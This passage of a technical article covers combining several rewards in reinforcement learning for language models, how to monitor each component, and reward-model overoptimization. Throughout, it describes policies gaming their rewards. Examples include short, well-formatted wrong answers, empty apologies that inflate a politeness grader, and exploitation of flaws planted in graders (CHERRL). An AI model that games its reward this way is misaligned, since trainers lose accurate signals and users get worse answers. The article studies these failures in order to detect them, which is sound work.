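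The theorem assumes that f is strictly higher for a single success than for none. It models the average update, without sampling noise, clipping or a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and its conclusion describes the limit of infinite training. Approaching that limit can take very long near the edges. With ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, one starting point needed a million steps.

The most consequential assumption is that no action in the model reliably achieves both rewards, so joint success happens by luck and the policy can't learn to repeat it. In the earlier four-type example, correct and short responses were a separate type, and they eventually displaced all the others. If the model here had a fourth action that earned both rewards 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, its average sum would be 1.20, higher than the other two, and training on the exact average reward would converge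 to that action. The theorem therefore applies to skills that the policy can't combine, or can't yet combine.

### The same failure in language models

Training runs suggest that policies often fail to combine the behaviours that different rewards encourage. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right. Training on correctness alone reached 0.634, with answers averaging 310 tokens. Training on the sum of the two rewards reached only 0.220, with answers averaging nine tokens and containing just a template and a guessed number.

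Correctness did not fall below its starting point in that run, because the untrained model scored only 0.076. Its answers averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so many were probably cut off before reaching a result. The loss is therefore relative to what the same training could have achieved. Programming shows a clearer loss. With an additional reward for programs that run in under 60 milliseconds, pass@4 fell from 0.459 before training to 0.350, while training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593.

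A reward that almost no correct answer can satisfy does more harm. When the team rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for about 5% of the problems, nearly every answer became negative and pass@4 on Qwen3-4B dropped to 0.041. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, stayed at 98% to 101% of the correctness-only run's accuracy for most of training, then fell to 6%.

Yuan and colleagues observed a faster version of this with three ordinary rewards for maths: accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy dropped from 0.258 to 0.090. A wrong answer that was short and well formatted still earned 2 out of 3. Once such answers dominated, most groups contained few correct ones for the policy to learn from.

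### Does normalising each component help?

The theorem doesn't cover rules that normalise each component separately, and the experimental results for these rules seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues report that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO, while Li and colleagues report that a similar method, MO-GRPO, collapses just as the plain sum does. With equal weights, GDPO and MO-GRPO are nearly the same. GDPO adds the batch step, but this seems unlikely to explain the opposite outcomes because it rescales every advantage in a batch by a common factor.

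| Experiment | Before training | Sum normalised | Each component normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B, format reward | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues: AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1-7B, 4,000-token limit | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Yuan and colleagues: three maths tests, Qwen3-4B, format and length rewards | 55.9% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Li and colleagues: maths, Qwen3-4B, 200-token limit | 7.6% | 22.0% | 21.7% |
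| Li and colleagues: programs, Qwen3-4B, 60-millisecond limit | 45.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |

The figures are correctness scores. The last two rows give pass@4, so comparisons make sense only within a row.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to compare GDPO with GRPO or with the untrained model. Liu and colleagues compare it with GRPO, and GDPO usually does better. But on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, all three models they trained were less accurate after GDPO than before any training. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy fell by 2.3 points, while the share of its answers over the limit fell from 85.6% to 0.2%. In Yuan and colleagues' test, GDPO also did much better than GRPO but slightly worse than the untrained model.

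The tasks also differ in how often a response satisfies both rewards. On the easier MATH test, 93.6% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers were correct before training and 74% were within 4,000 tokens, so at least two thirds met both conditions. In the 200-token experiment, 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers were both correct and within the limit before training. In tool calling, correct calls tend to be well formed too.

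Normalising each reward component separately can give a wrong answer a larger advantage than a correct one. Suppose that, of eight rollouts, six are correct and long, one is wrong and long, and one is wrong and short. GRPO gives the correct answers and the short wrong one the same advantage, +0.38, because each has a total reward of 1. With each component normalised, the correct answers get +0.20 and the short wrong one gets +0.91. Only one answer is short, so the brevity reward has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it gives that answer a large bonus. If several of the correct answers were also short, this bonus would shrink.

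Li and colleagues found a matching threshold when they ran MO-GRPO in their two-channel model. With ρ = 0.9 and eight rollouts per group, the auxiliary-favouring action took over when η was below about 0.18. Above that, the outcome depended on the starting policy, and one that mostly pursued the primary task could keep doing so. The threshold rose to 0.49 for ρ = 0.8, so the rewards must be much more compatible when the primary task is harder. These are numerical results for a toy policy, but they could explain both sets of experiments.

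Another option is to leave out the division. In the two-channel model, this restores the meaning of the weights, because the primary-favouring action wins whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. In five tool-calling runs by Liu and colleagues, however, this variant learned to make correct calls about as well as GRPO but ended with 0% of responses in the required format.

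### Lower weights, penalties and constraints

Giving the auxiliary reward less weight is not a dependable remedy. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, Qwen3-4B stayed accurate (0.616), while Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy collapsed to 0.040. With the same weights on correctness and brevity, both models ended far below correctness-only training. In Liu and colleagues' maths runs, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

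Much of this happens because the weight cancels out. When a group contains no correct answer, GRPO gives the full advantage for brevity, however small brevity's weight. Li and colleagues calculated which weights are safe in their model when no response can satisfy both rewards. At ρ = 0.9, any auxiliary weight below the primary one was safe. At ρ = 0.3, starting from a policy that already favoured the auxiliary reward, they found no safe weight down to a thousandth of the primary one. Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so a weight that works for some prompts may harm training on others.

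Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't make summing the rewards work either. At a coefficient of 0.01 the policy still collapsed, and at 1 it learned almost nothing.

Constraints replace the fixed weight with a target. The version that Li and colleagues tested trains on correctness plus ν times the auxiliary reward, where ν rises while fewer than half of the responses earn the auxiliary reward and falls once more than half do. This is meant to stop rewarding brevity once enough responses are brief. On Qwen3-4B, ν would fall to zero within about twenty steps of passing the target, after which the policy trained on correctness alone. It still ended at 0.222, presumably because by then the policy produced so few worked solutions that there was little left to reinforce.

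This is weak evidence against constraints in general. The target was a minimum for brevity, with nothing to stop correctness from falling. A trainer who cares most about correctness could set a minimum for that instead and improve brevity only as far as that minimum allows. On two Llama models with a 128-token limit, the same constrained rule kept accuracy above 0.6, compared with 0.766 for training on correctness alone.

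### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A *gate* makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one. Li and colleagues' method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), combines a primary score P and an auxiliary score A as

f(P, A) = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it is short, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. A short wrong answer can therefore never have a positive advantage. In the two-channel model, the policy ends at the primary-favouring action from any starting point whenever λ and ρ are both positive.

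On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, TAG reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for summing the rewards and 0.634 for training on correctness alone. TAG's answers were 44% shorter than those from correctness-only training. With three rewards (correctness, brevity and negative answers), 45.2% of single attempts were correct with TAG, compared with 1.8% with the sum.

Liu and colleagues had tested essentially the same idea by giving the length reward only for correct answers. Adding that to an equally weighted correctness reward gives P × (1 + A), which is TAG with λ = 1 apart from a constant factor that GRPO's normalisation cancels. With GDPO, this gate raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME accuracy after training from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. It also raised the share of answers that exceeded the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weights had a more predictable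 effect with the gate.

On the Llama models, TAG's accuracy was 0.657 and 0.627, well below 0.766 and, for the larger model, not far above the constrained rule. After TAG training, 37% of Qwen3-4B's answers were short and wrong, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone, even though TAG's gate never rewards such answers. This is probably due to the spillover between prompts described earlier, in which the policy learns to be brief on problems it can solve and then is also brief on problems where it needed the extra steps.

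A gate also works poorly early in training on hard tasks. If all eight attempts fail, as they nearly always do when successes are very rare, all eight totals are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Training on correctness alone has the same weakness, but a gate also switches off the auxiliary rewards, which might have given the policy something to learn from.

A *smooth* gate helps by giving partial credit. It multiplies the auxiliary reward by a graded correctness score instead of a pass or fail, so an answer that is 30% right still receives some reward. However, this slightly weakens the protection against trading correctness for auxiliary reward. With the formula above and λ = 1, a short answer that is 30% right receives 0.30, more than the 0.25 for a long answer that is 50% right. The coding reward in *CorrGRPO* avoids that trade by combining partial credit with a strict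 gate. It gives small rewards for valid syntax, successful compilation and running without errors, each of which requires the one before, and gives the speed reward only to programs that pass every test.

All gates require a choice of primary reward. TAG can make this choice automatically by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least from its original distribution. It picked correctness in every experiment, and the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as much. The reasoning is that shortcuts, such as always answering with a fixed negative number, are very rare in the original model, so learning them requires a large change. But small movement doesn't prove that a reward measures the right thing, and most trainers already know whether they care more about correctness or brevity.

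### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues keep the sum but adjust its weights during training. Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) computes a priority for each component by multiplying three factors. The first grows as the component's average falls below the average of all components, the second grows with the component's variability relative to its own average, and the third grows when its score has stalled or is declining. AMRP then scales the priorities to give weights that average 1.

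Suppose accuracy averages 0.25 and format and length both average 0.90, with no recent change in any of them. The default settings then give accuracy a weight of about 2.67 and the other two about 0.17 each. With equal weights of 1, a wrong answer that is short and well formatted would score 2, while a correct answer that is long and badly formatted would score 1. With the new weights, the wrong answer scores about 0.33 and the correct one about 2.67.

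For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on three maths tests was 60.7% with AMRP, 37.5% with fixed equal weights and 55.9% before training. AMRP's higher accuracy came with lower scores for format (70.2 against 94.4 with fixed weights) and length (69.3 against 94.2), although both were still above their levels before training. The plain average of the three scores was higher with fixed weights, at 75.4 against 66.8. AMRP looks like the better method here because accuracy matters most in maths, but the weighting formula doesn't include that judgement about the task.

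The formula shifts weight based only on which reward lags. That suits maths, where accuracy is the hard part, but if correctness were easy and brevity hard, AMRP would shift weight towards brevity. A grader that seldom gives high marks, perhaps because its instructions are faulty, would also gain weight because its scores would stay low. Yuan and colleagues caution that adaptive weighting doesn't validate the rewards, so errors and biases in the graders can still pass into the model.

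## Tracking each component during training

Adaptive weighting requires a running record of every component, and trainers can keep the same record when their weights are fixed. This takes little extra work because the graders have already scored each rollout. Liu and colleagues, for example, plot correctness and format as separate curves for their tool-calling runs. In a traded-off decline, one of these curves will fall. But an average can stay level while many prompts get worse, and noise can make a harmless dip look like a decline, so trainers need to choose carefully what they plot and when to act on it.

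### What to record

The record should start with raw scores, before any weighting or normalisation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes a schedule that gradually phases in two of the rewards. Under such a schedule, the total changes even if the model's answers, and therefore their raw scores, stay the same.

| Figure for each component | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
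|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score over all rollouts | An overall gain or loss |
| Lower tail | Average over the worst-scoring tenth of prompts | Failures behind a steady mean |
| Within-group spread | Standard deviation among the rollouts for one prompt, averaged over prompts | How much the component can influence the update |
| Groups with no spread | Share of groups in which all rollouts score the same | Prompts on which the component has no influence |
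| Saturation | Share of rollouts with the maximum score | A component with little left to gain |
| Correlation with other components | Correlation within groups, for each pair | Behaviours that have begun to conflict |
| Covariance with the advantage | Average of score × advantage | The direction in which the update pushes the score |

The covariance between a component's score and the advantage can turn negative before the component's mean score visibly falls. Advantages average zero within a group, so the covariance is the average of score times advantage. For the four refund replies in the first section, it is +0.43 for correctness, +0.25 for brevity and −0.05 for politeness. Four replies are weak evidence, but with 512 rollouts and the same variation in politeness, the standard error would be under 0.01. If the politeness covariance stayed at −0.05 for many steps, the trainers could expect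 politeness to drop.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about his own small-scale training runs, advises checking how much each component really contributes, because its coefficient can be misleading. For a weighted sum, one way to do this is to calculate component k's share of the total's variance:

share of k = w_k × Cov(r_k, R) / Var(R).

The shares add up to 100%. In the refund example, they are 77% for correctness, 27% for brevity and −4% for politeness, even though politeness has a weight of 0.2.

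A component can have no spread within a group because every rollout passed or because every rollout failed, so these groups need separate counts. If every prompt has a 99% pass rate on a safety check, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no failure, which is a good result. If every rollout in a group fails, the policy has no success to learn from. Trainers can also directly count the most worrying groups, where correctness has no spread but the total reward does, so brevity or format determines the whole update.

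This count also helps interpret a flat reward curve. Verma treats a flat curve as a possible delay if most groups still contain different scores, and as a loss of learning signal if most don't. Even then, the policy may still be learning from the remaining groups. One of his maths runs improved despite having zero loss on 70% of its steps.

Correlations between components affect the size of the update as well as its direction. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* notes that negative covariance can shrink GRPO's denominator, the standard deviation of total reward, and so amplify noise. Suppose two components each have a standard deviation of 0.3. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.42 if they are uncorrelated, but 0.13 if their correlation is −0.9. With the negative correlation, the same small difference in total reward produces an advantage about three times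 as large.

### How a mean hides a loss

Suppose 90% of prompts gain 2 points on correctness and 10% lose 15. The mean changes by

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 15 = +0.3 points.

The curve goes up slightly, while customers who ask one kind of question get much worse answers.

A similar pattern appears in Yuan and colleagues' experiments on answers with citations, which rewarded correctness and citation quality. With fixed equal weights for the two rewards, Qwen3-4B's average correctness on two question sets rose from 37.1 to 38.4. Its correctness score rose from 52.1 to 58.8 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, but fell from 22.2 to 18.0 on ELI5, which asks for longer explanations. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 33.7 to 37.4, while its ELI5 score fell from 21.7 to 14.8.

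Trainers should therefore calculate every figure in the table separately for each type of prompt. Training batches aren't ideal because their prompts change from step to step. Some methods also replace groups of responses that all received the same reward, so the mix of prompts shifts as the policy improves. To avoid this, trainers can keep a fixed set of prompts out of training and generate new responses to them at regular intervals, using the same sampling settings and the same version of each grader every time. The scores are still not a held-out measure, because the graders also supply the training reward.

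The prompt set has to be large enough to measure changes in its smallest category. With 50 prompts of one type, a 70% pass rate and one response per prompt, sampling noise gives a standard error of up to 6.5 points. Sampling eight responses per prompt reduces that to at most 2.3 points. A 15-point drop would then be obvious, but a 2-point drop could easily be noise.

The lower tail of a component's scores can reveal a loss in a category that nobody thought to define. For a pass-or-fail component, trainers should calculate each prompt's pass rate and average the worst tenth of those rates, because a low percentile of the individual scores would usually be 0. The lower tail misses prompts whose pass rates fall from 95% to 80%, because they still aren't among the worst. A list of the prompts whose pass rates fell most would include them, along with some whose rates fell only by chance.

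### Counting behaviours that earn no reward

A few lines of code can count things that no component scores. Useful counters for most language models include:

- response length (the median, the longest 5%, and the share that reach the limit)
- turns and tool calls per episode, and how many searches repeat an earlier one
- refusals, separately for prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer
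- responses that the grading program can't parse.

Counters can reveal a change in how the model earns its reward. Verma describes runs in which the median response gets longer while correctness stays level, so tokens per correct answer rise. When he trained a search agent on correctness alone, it made many redundant searches, which could look like thoroughness on a chart but did not improve its answers.

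Trainers can also compute the covariance between the advantage and a counter, such as the number of refusals of harmless questions. If the covariance is positive, they can check which reward component gives those refusals high scores.

A change in either direction may matter. A drop in response length could mean that the model has become concise or that it has stopped working through problems, and the only way to tell is to check the other figures or read the responses.

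### Choosing when to raise an alarm

The simplest alarm is a fixed threshold. Verma suggests intervening when entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, stays below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps. He also suggests a limit of about 0.5 on the KL divergence from the reference model. He calls these numbers starting points, and they would transfer poorly because entropy varied widely across his own runs. One version of his search agent began at an entropy of 0.188, a later version was settling towards 0.64, and a larger model in another experiment sustained values as high as 3.84 with one training method.

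A threshold based on the metric's own baseline and normal variation is easier to reuse. Trainers can estimate this variation, σ, by repeatedly measuring the metric on fresh responses from one unchanged checkpoint and calculating the standard deviation. If the readings are normally distributed, an alarm set 2.33σ below the baseline goes off by chance on 1% of them.

That sounds strict, but it isn't once there are many metrics. Five components with four figures each make 20 metrics. If the trainers take 100 readings of each, the expected number of false alarms is

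20 × 100 × 0.01 = 20.

False alarms on correlated metrics will often go off together, but the expected number is still 20. People soon learn to ignore a system like that. Reducing the expected number to one per run requires a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000, or a threshold 3.29σ below the baseline. A lasting fall of one σ would then take an average of 91 readings to trigger an alarm, which is nearly the whole run.

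A *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines evidence from successive readings. To detect a fall, set S_0 = 0 and update it after each reading x_t:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (m − x_t)/σ − k).

Here m is the baseline mean, and the alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k makes the sum return to zero while the metric stays near its baseline. The usual value of k is half the fall that the trainers want to detect, so k = 0.5 for a fall of one σ. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real falls.

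Suppose politeness has a baseline of 0.70 and a σ of 0.02, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Six readings are 0.69, 0.67, 0.68, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.65. The cumulative sum goes 0, 1, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6.5, so it passes h and triggers the alarm at the sixth reading. A fixed threshold 3.29σ below the baseline would be 0.634, and none of these readings falls that low.

| Rule | Expected false alarms, 20 metrics × 100 readings | Average readings to detect a fall of 1σ | Average readings to detect a fall of 3σ |
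|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 2.33σ | 20 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Fixed threshold, 3.29σ | 1 | 91 | 2.6 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 5 | about 2 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 5.75 | about 1 | 12 | 2.9 |

The cumulative sum is far better than a fixed threshold at detecting small, lasting falls, but has no advantage for sudden large ones. Trainers can use both, setting the fixed threshold high enough that only drastic changes trigger it.

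These calculations assume independent readings around a constant baseline. In training, successive readings are often correlated, and many metrics are supposed to rise. If correctness climbs from 0.60 to 0.80 and then drops to 0.70, a test for falls below the original baseline may never trigger. Trainers can compare each reading with an average from some fixed number of steps earlier, or raise the baseline whenever the metric has held a new high for several readings. They should then try the rule on old runs that went well, because the formula's false-alarm rate will no longer be accurate.

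### A search agent that got worse at answering

The most detailed example of such a decline comes from Verma's search agent. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia text. The reward was a weighted sum of five components. Two were positive. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer, and grounding compares the answer with the retrieved passages. The other three penalized the cost of tool calls and turns, repeated searches, and malformed tool calls. A wrong answer could still earn the grounding reward and avoid all the penalties.

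Verma also measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, on questions outside the training set.

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | grounding improving, number of searches under control |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | collapse | bad | responses became very long and hit the length limit |
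| 1,416 | second collapse | bad | he had doubled the length limit |

In Verma's table, exact match had already fallen by about 7 points at step 1,000, although he writes that reward and accuracy rose together until they diverged at step 1,302. An alarm that checked exact match at step 1,000 could have caught the decline 300 steps before the collapse, even though the reward and the grounding score still looked good at that point.

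He also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but at step 1,000 it made only about one search per question. One search followed by an answer copied from the retrieved text would fit the rewards better, because it would score well on grounding and avoid most of the cost and repetition penalties, even when the passage didn't contain the right answer. This is a guess, since the timeline doesn't include the individual answers.

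The timeline also omits the F1 component. If F1 fell during training, it was traded off against other reward components, and its curve would have shown the decline. If F1 held steady while exact match fell, partial credit masked the loss in exact match. The total, the grounding score and the exact-match results fit either explanation.

Training collapsed again after Verma doubled the length limit, and he concluded that the structure of the reward was the root cause. The second collapse does suggest that the original limit wasn't the whole problem. However, a later run also used a plain sum, without making the other rewards depend on correctness, and it didn't collapse, though its results were poorer. The sum may explain the fall in accuracy, while something else, such as unstable exploration, may have contributed to the final collapse.

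The evidence is one author's account of a small number of runs. Verma calculates that his results vary so much between random seeds that it would take about 16 runs per method to establish a 5-point difference. Many of his early tests used only about 36 questions from each dataset. If the two exact-match averages came from tests of that size on six datasets, the 95% margin of error on their difference would be about 8 points, slightly more than the observed fall. Two larger evaluations of a later checkpoint gave 30.8% and 23.1%, and he has not established why they differ. The search agent usefully illustrates how a healthy-looking reward can accompany falling accuracy, but its exact figures deserve little weight.

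### Turn counts as an early warning

In a separate series of four runs, Verma normalised each of the five components before adding them, much as GDPO does. About 15 training steps before the reward fell, the number of turns per episode jumped. The agent had begun to take erratic numbers of search-and-read steps while its average reward still looked normal. He suggests treating a turn count above 1.5 times its baseline as a warning, then saving a checkpoint and lowering the learning rate or controlling entropy.

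The idea is plausible because an agent can change how it works before its answers get much worse. The 15-step lead is less certain. One of the four runs ended at about step 213 when it ran out of memory, and another had learned nothing when it was stopped at about step 250. That leaves few clear collapses for estimating a typical lead.

Verma presents the factor of 1.5 as a rule of thumb, and trainers have several reasons to adjust it:

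- **Noise:** If episodes average 2 turns with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 512 episodes has a standard error of only 0.04. A 10% increase would already be far outside the sampling noise, so a cumulative-sum test could respond much sooner.
- **Limits:** In one configuration the agent could take at most four turns. With a baseline above 2.7, the average could never reach 1.5 times that level.
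- **Direction:** An agent that stops searching and answers from memory takes fewer turns, so an alarm for increases would stay silent.
- **Useful changes:** A later version of the agent began answering some questions that require several facts when it learned to make about 2.5 searches per question. From a baseline below about 1.7, that improvement would have set off the same rule if applied to searches.

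Trainers can test the lead time between turn count and reward on their own past runs by shifting one curve against the other and finding the shift that gives the strongest correlation. Correlating step-to-step changes is more reliable than correlating the raw curves, because two curves that both trend upwards will correlate at almost any shift.

### A faster decline in maths training

The maths experiment by Yuan and colleagues provides independent evidence from a different task, and it includes the component curves missing from Verma's timeline. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy collapsed and responses became much shorter, while the sum of the format and length scores rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. A chart of the total would have shown rapid progress, but the accuracy curve and the length counter both changed sharply.

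The team also counted responses that were wrong, well formatted and short. Separate averages can't always show how common this combination is. If each score was 0 or 1, the averages at step 40 imply that at least 79% of responses had all three properties, but the averages at step 35 were compatible with anything from none to more than half. A joint count could have revealed the combination as it began to spread.

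The decline was fast enough for some common monitoring practices to miss its start. A test every 50 steps could have missed it altogether. Smoothing would also delay the signal. Yuan and colleagues smooth each component's average by adding a fraction ρ of the previous value to 1 − ρ of the new batch's average. If ρ is 0.9, the smoothed average shows only 41% of a sudden drop after five steps. Keeping the unsmoothed batch averages therefore helps trainers catch sudden changes, even if they use smoothed curves for slow ones.

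Tests after training confirmed that the accuracy loss went beyond the training batches. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 72.0% on MATH-500, from 55.3% to 33.8% on AMC, and from 26.0% to 6.8% on the harder AIME problems. The plain average of accuracy, format and length on these tests still rose from 46.0 to 75.4.

The same rewards and weights affected DeepSeek-Math-7B differently, raising its average accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%. Trainers who reuse a reward that worked well on one model still need to track its components on the next.

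### Losses that leave the curves looking healthy

Component curves and counters are best for detecting traded-off declines and early instability, because these move some recorded figure in the wrong direction. A gamed component is much harder to notice, because all the figures in the table come from the same grader and share its mistakes. If the shop's assistant learns to apologise instead of addressing complaints, the mean, lower tail and saturation figure for politeness can all improve. A counter for apologies might raise suspicion, but the trainers would have to anticipate the trick to add one.

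Behaviours with neither a component nor a counter can disappear unnoticed. When the shop's assistant stops warning customers about their purchase history, its replies may get only one sentence shorter. That may not set off a length alarm, and an alarm wouldn't identify the missing warning anyway. A counter can also fail because the fixed prompts never call for the behaviour, for example when a set meant to track sycophancy has no prompts in which the user is mistaken.

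## Comparing a component with a measure it was not trained on

A component's curve can't reveal that the policy is gaming the component, because the curve combines two changes. Write a grader's score as r = q + e, where q is the real quality of a response and e is the grader's error. Over a stretch of training,

change in r = change in q + change in e.

The curve for the shop assistant's politeness score can show the same 0.10 rise for different reasons. The assistant's politeness may have improved by 0.10, or it may have fallen by 0.06 while the grader's error grew by 0.16, as with the empty apologies described earlier.

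If trainers also score the same replies with a held-out measure, h = q + e′, they can subtract one from the other:

change in (r − h) = change in e − change in e′.

If e′ stays constant, h falls by 0.06 and the gap grows by 0.16, which is the full growth in the first grader's error. But if the apologies raise e′ by half as much as they raise the first grader's error, h rises by 0.02. Both curves then rise, which suggests an improvement. The comparison therefore works only to the extent that the two measures have different errors.

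### The rise and fall of true reward

Researchers had often seen models score well on a learned reward while getting worse, but human ratings were too expensive for careful measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

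Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants and the starting policy scores 0. The slope is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

The gold score at this peak is β × d*. Dividing the formula by the peak score removes both constants and leaves x × (1 − log x), where x = d / d*.

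| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gold score, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | 0% |

Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. On this curve, a run with twice as many steps as it took to reach the peak would lose about 39% of the gain it had made by the peak, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. The curve is quite flat near the top, so a trainer with noisy measurements may not notice the decline until well after it has begun.

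Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise faster. A KL penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

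The paper also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It followed a different curve, d × (α − βd), and used far less divergence for the same amount of optimisation. A divergence that is safe with one method is therefore not necessarily safe with another. A trainer also can't calculate the peak in advance from the training reward, because fitting α and β requires gold scores.

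Later work supports the general pattern and clarifies how it depends on data, which Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that other researchers have since found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Their own contribution is a limit on the achievable gain, which grows roughly as

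√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Up to about K = log M, more optimisation can help. Beyond that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The proof models response quality as independent draws from a normal distribution. The team tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and plain log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely distinguishes the two rules. Tests with two larger reward models favoured the square root more clearly. Extra data helps slowly under either rule. By the square-root rule, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold,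 from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Both studies also used a single learned reward and a model in place of people. Their results give good reason to expect a peak, but a trainer with five reward components can't use them to predict when it will come.

### Grading the same responses twice

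*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical way to make this comparison for rubric-based rewards. Every 20 training steps, the team generates responses to test prompts unlike the training ones and grades each response twice, once with the training grader and once with a stronger model from a different family. It tracks both scores and the *overclaim fraction*, the share of rubric items that the training grader marks as satisfied but the stronger model does not.

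The team doesn't interpret the size of the gap, since a lenient grader will always score above a strict one. The gap can also widen while the responses improve. Suppose quality and the training grader's errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors have a quarter of the variance of quality. A formula in Gao and colleagues' paper then implies that each extra point of training score brings 0.8 points of quality, so the gap grows by 0.2.

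A held-out score that falls while the training score rises is the clearer warning. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a constant bias in the second grader can't cause this. However, a bias that depends on style could. If replies become longer and the second grader gives long replies lower scores, the held-out score may fall without any loss of quality.

Trainers also need enough prompts to tell whether h rose or fell. Because both checkpoints answer the same prompts, trainers should calculate the change in h for each prompt and average those changes. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.025, and an average fall of 0.06 is 2.4 standard errors. To detect an average fall of 0.03 four times out of five at the 5% significance level, they would need about 2,200 prompts.

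### Planting flaws in a grader

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they know the grader's main flaw because they put it there. One Qwen3.5-27B grader marks each response against a rubric. A second grader, using the same model, looks for one irrelevant feature, and the reward is

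rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present.

The features were particular words or phrases (such as "feel free"), a rigid three-part format, a warm closing tone, and praise for the response itself. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and medical conversations from HealthBench. Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset led to reward hacking. The tone bonus on VerInstruct and the format bonus on HealthBench did not, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features in those cases.

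The team dated the start of hacking to when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses containing the feature were both above their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The table also shows how the trained models scored on tests that were not part of the reward. The main test for the VerInstruct runs is IFBench, which measures instruction following, and the main test for the other runs is HealthBench itself. Arena-Hard is a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

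| Training | Odds ratio | Onset step | Main test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, instruction following | – | – | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| VerInstruct, no planted flaw | – | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Starting model, health | – | – | 42.8 | 10.3 |
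| HealthBench, no planted flaw | – | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses during the first 60 steps. Features with low ratios took longer to spread, which fits the covariance relation, since lower rubric scores partly offset their bonus. Six runs are a small basis for a general rule, but the range of onset times matters in practice because half of these runs looked healthy for 300 steps before the policy began to exploit the flaw. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset for words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70.

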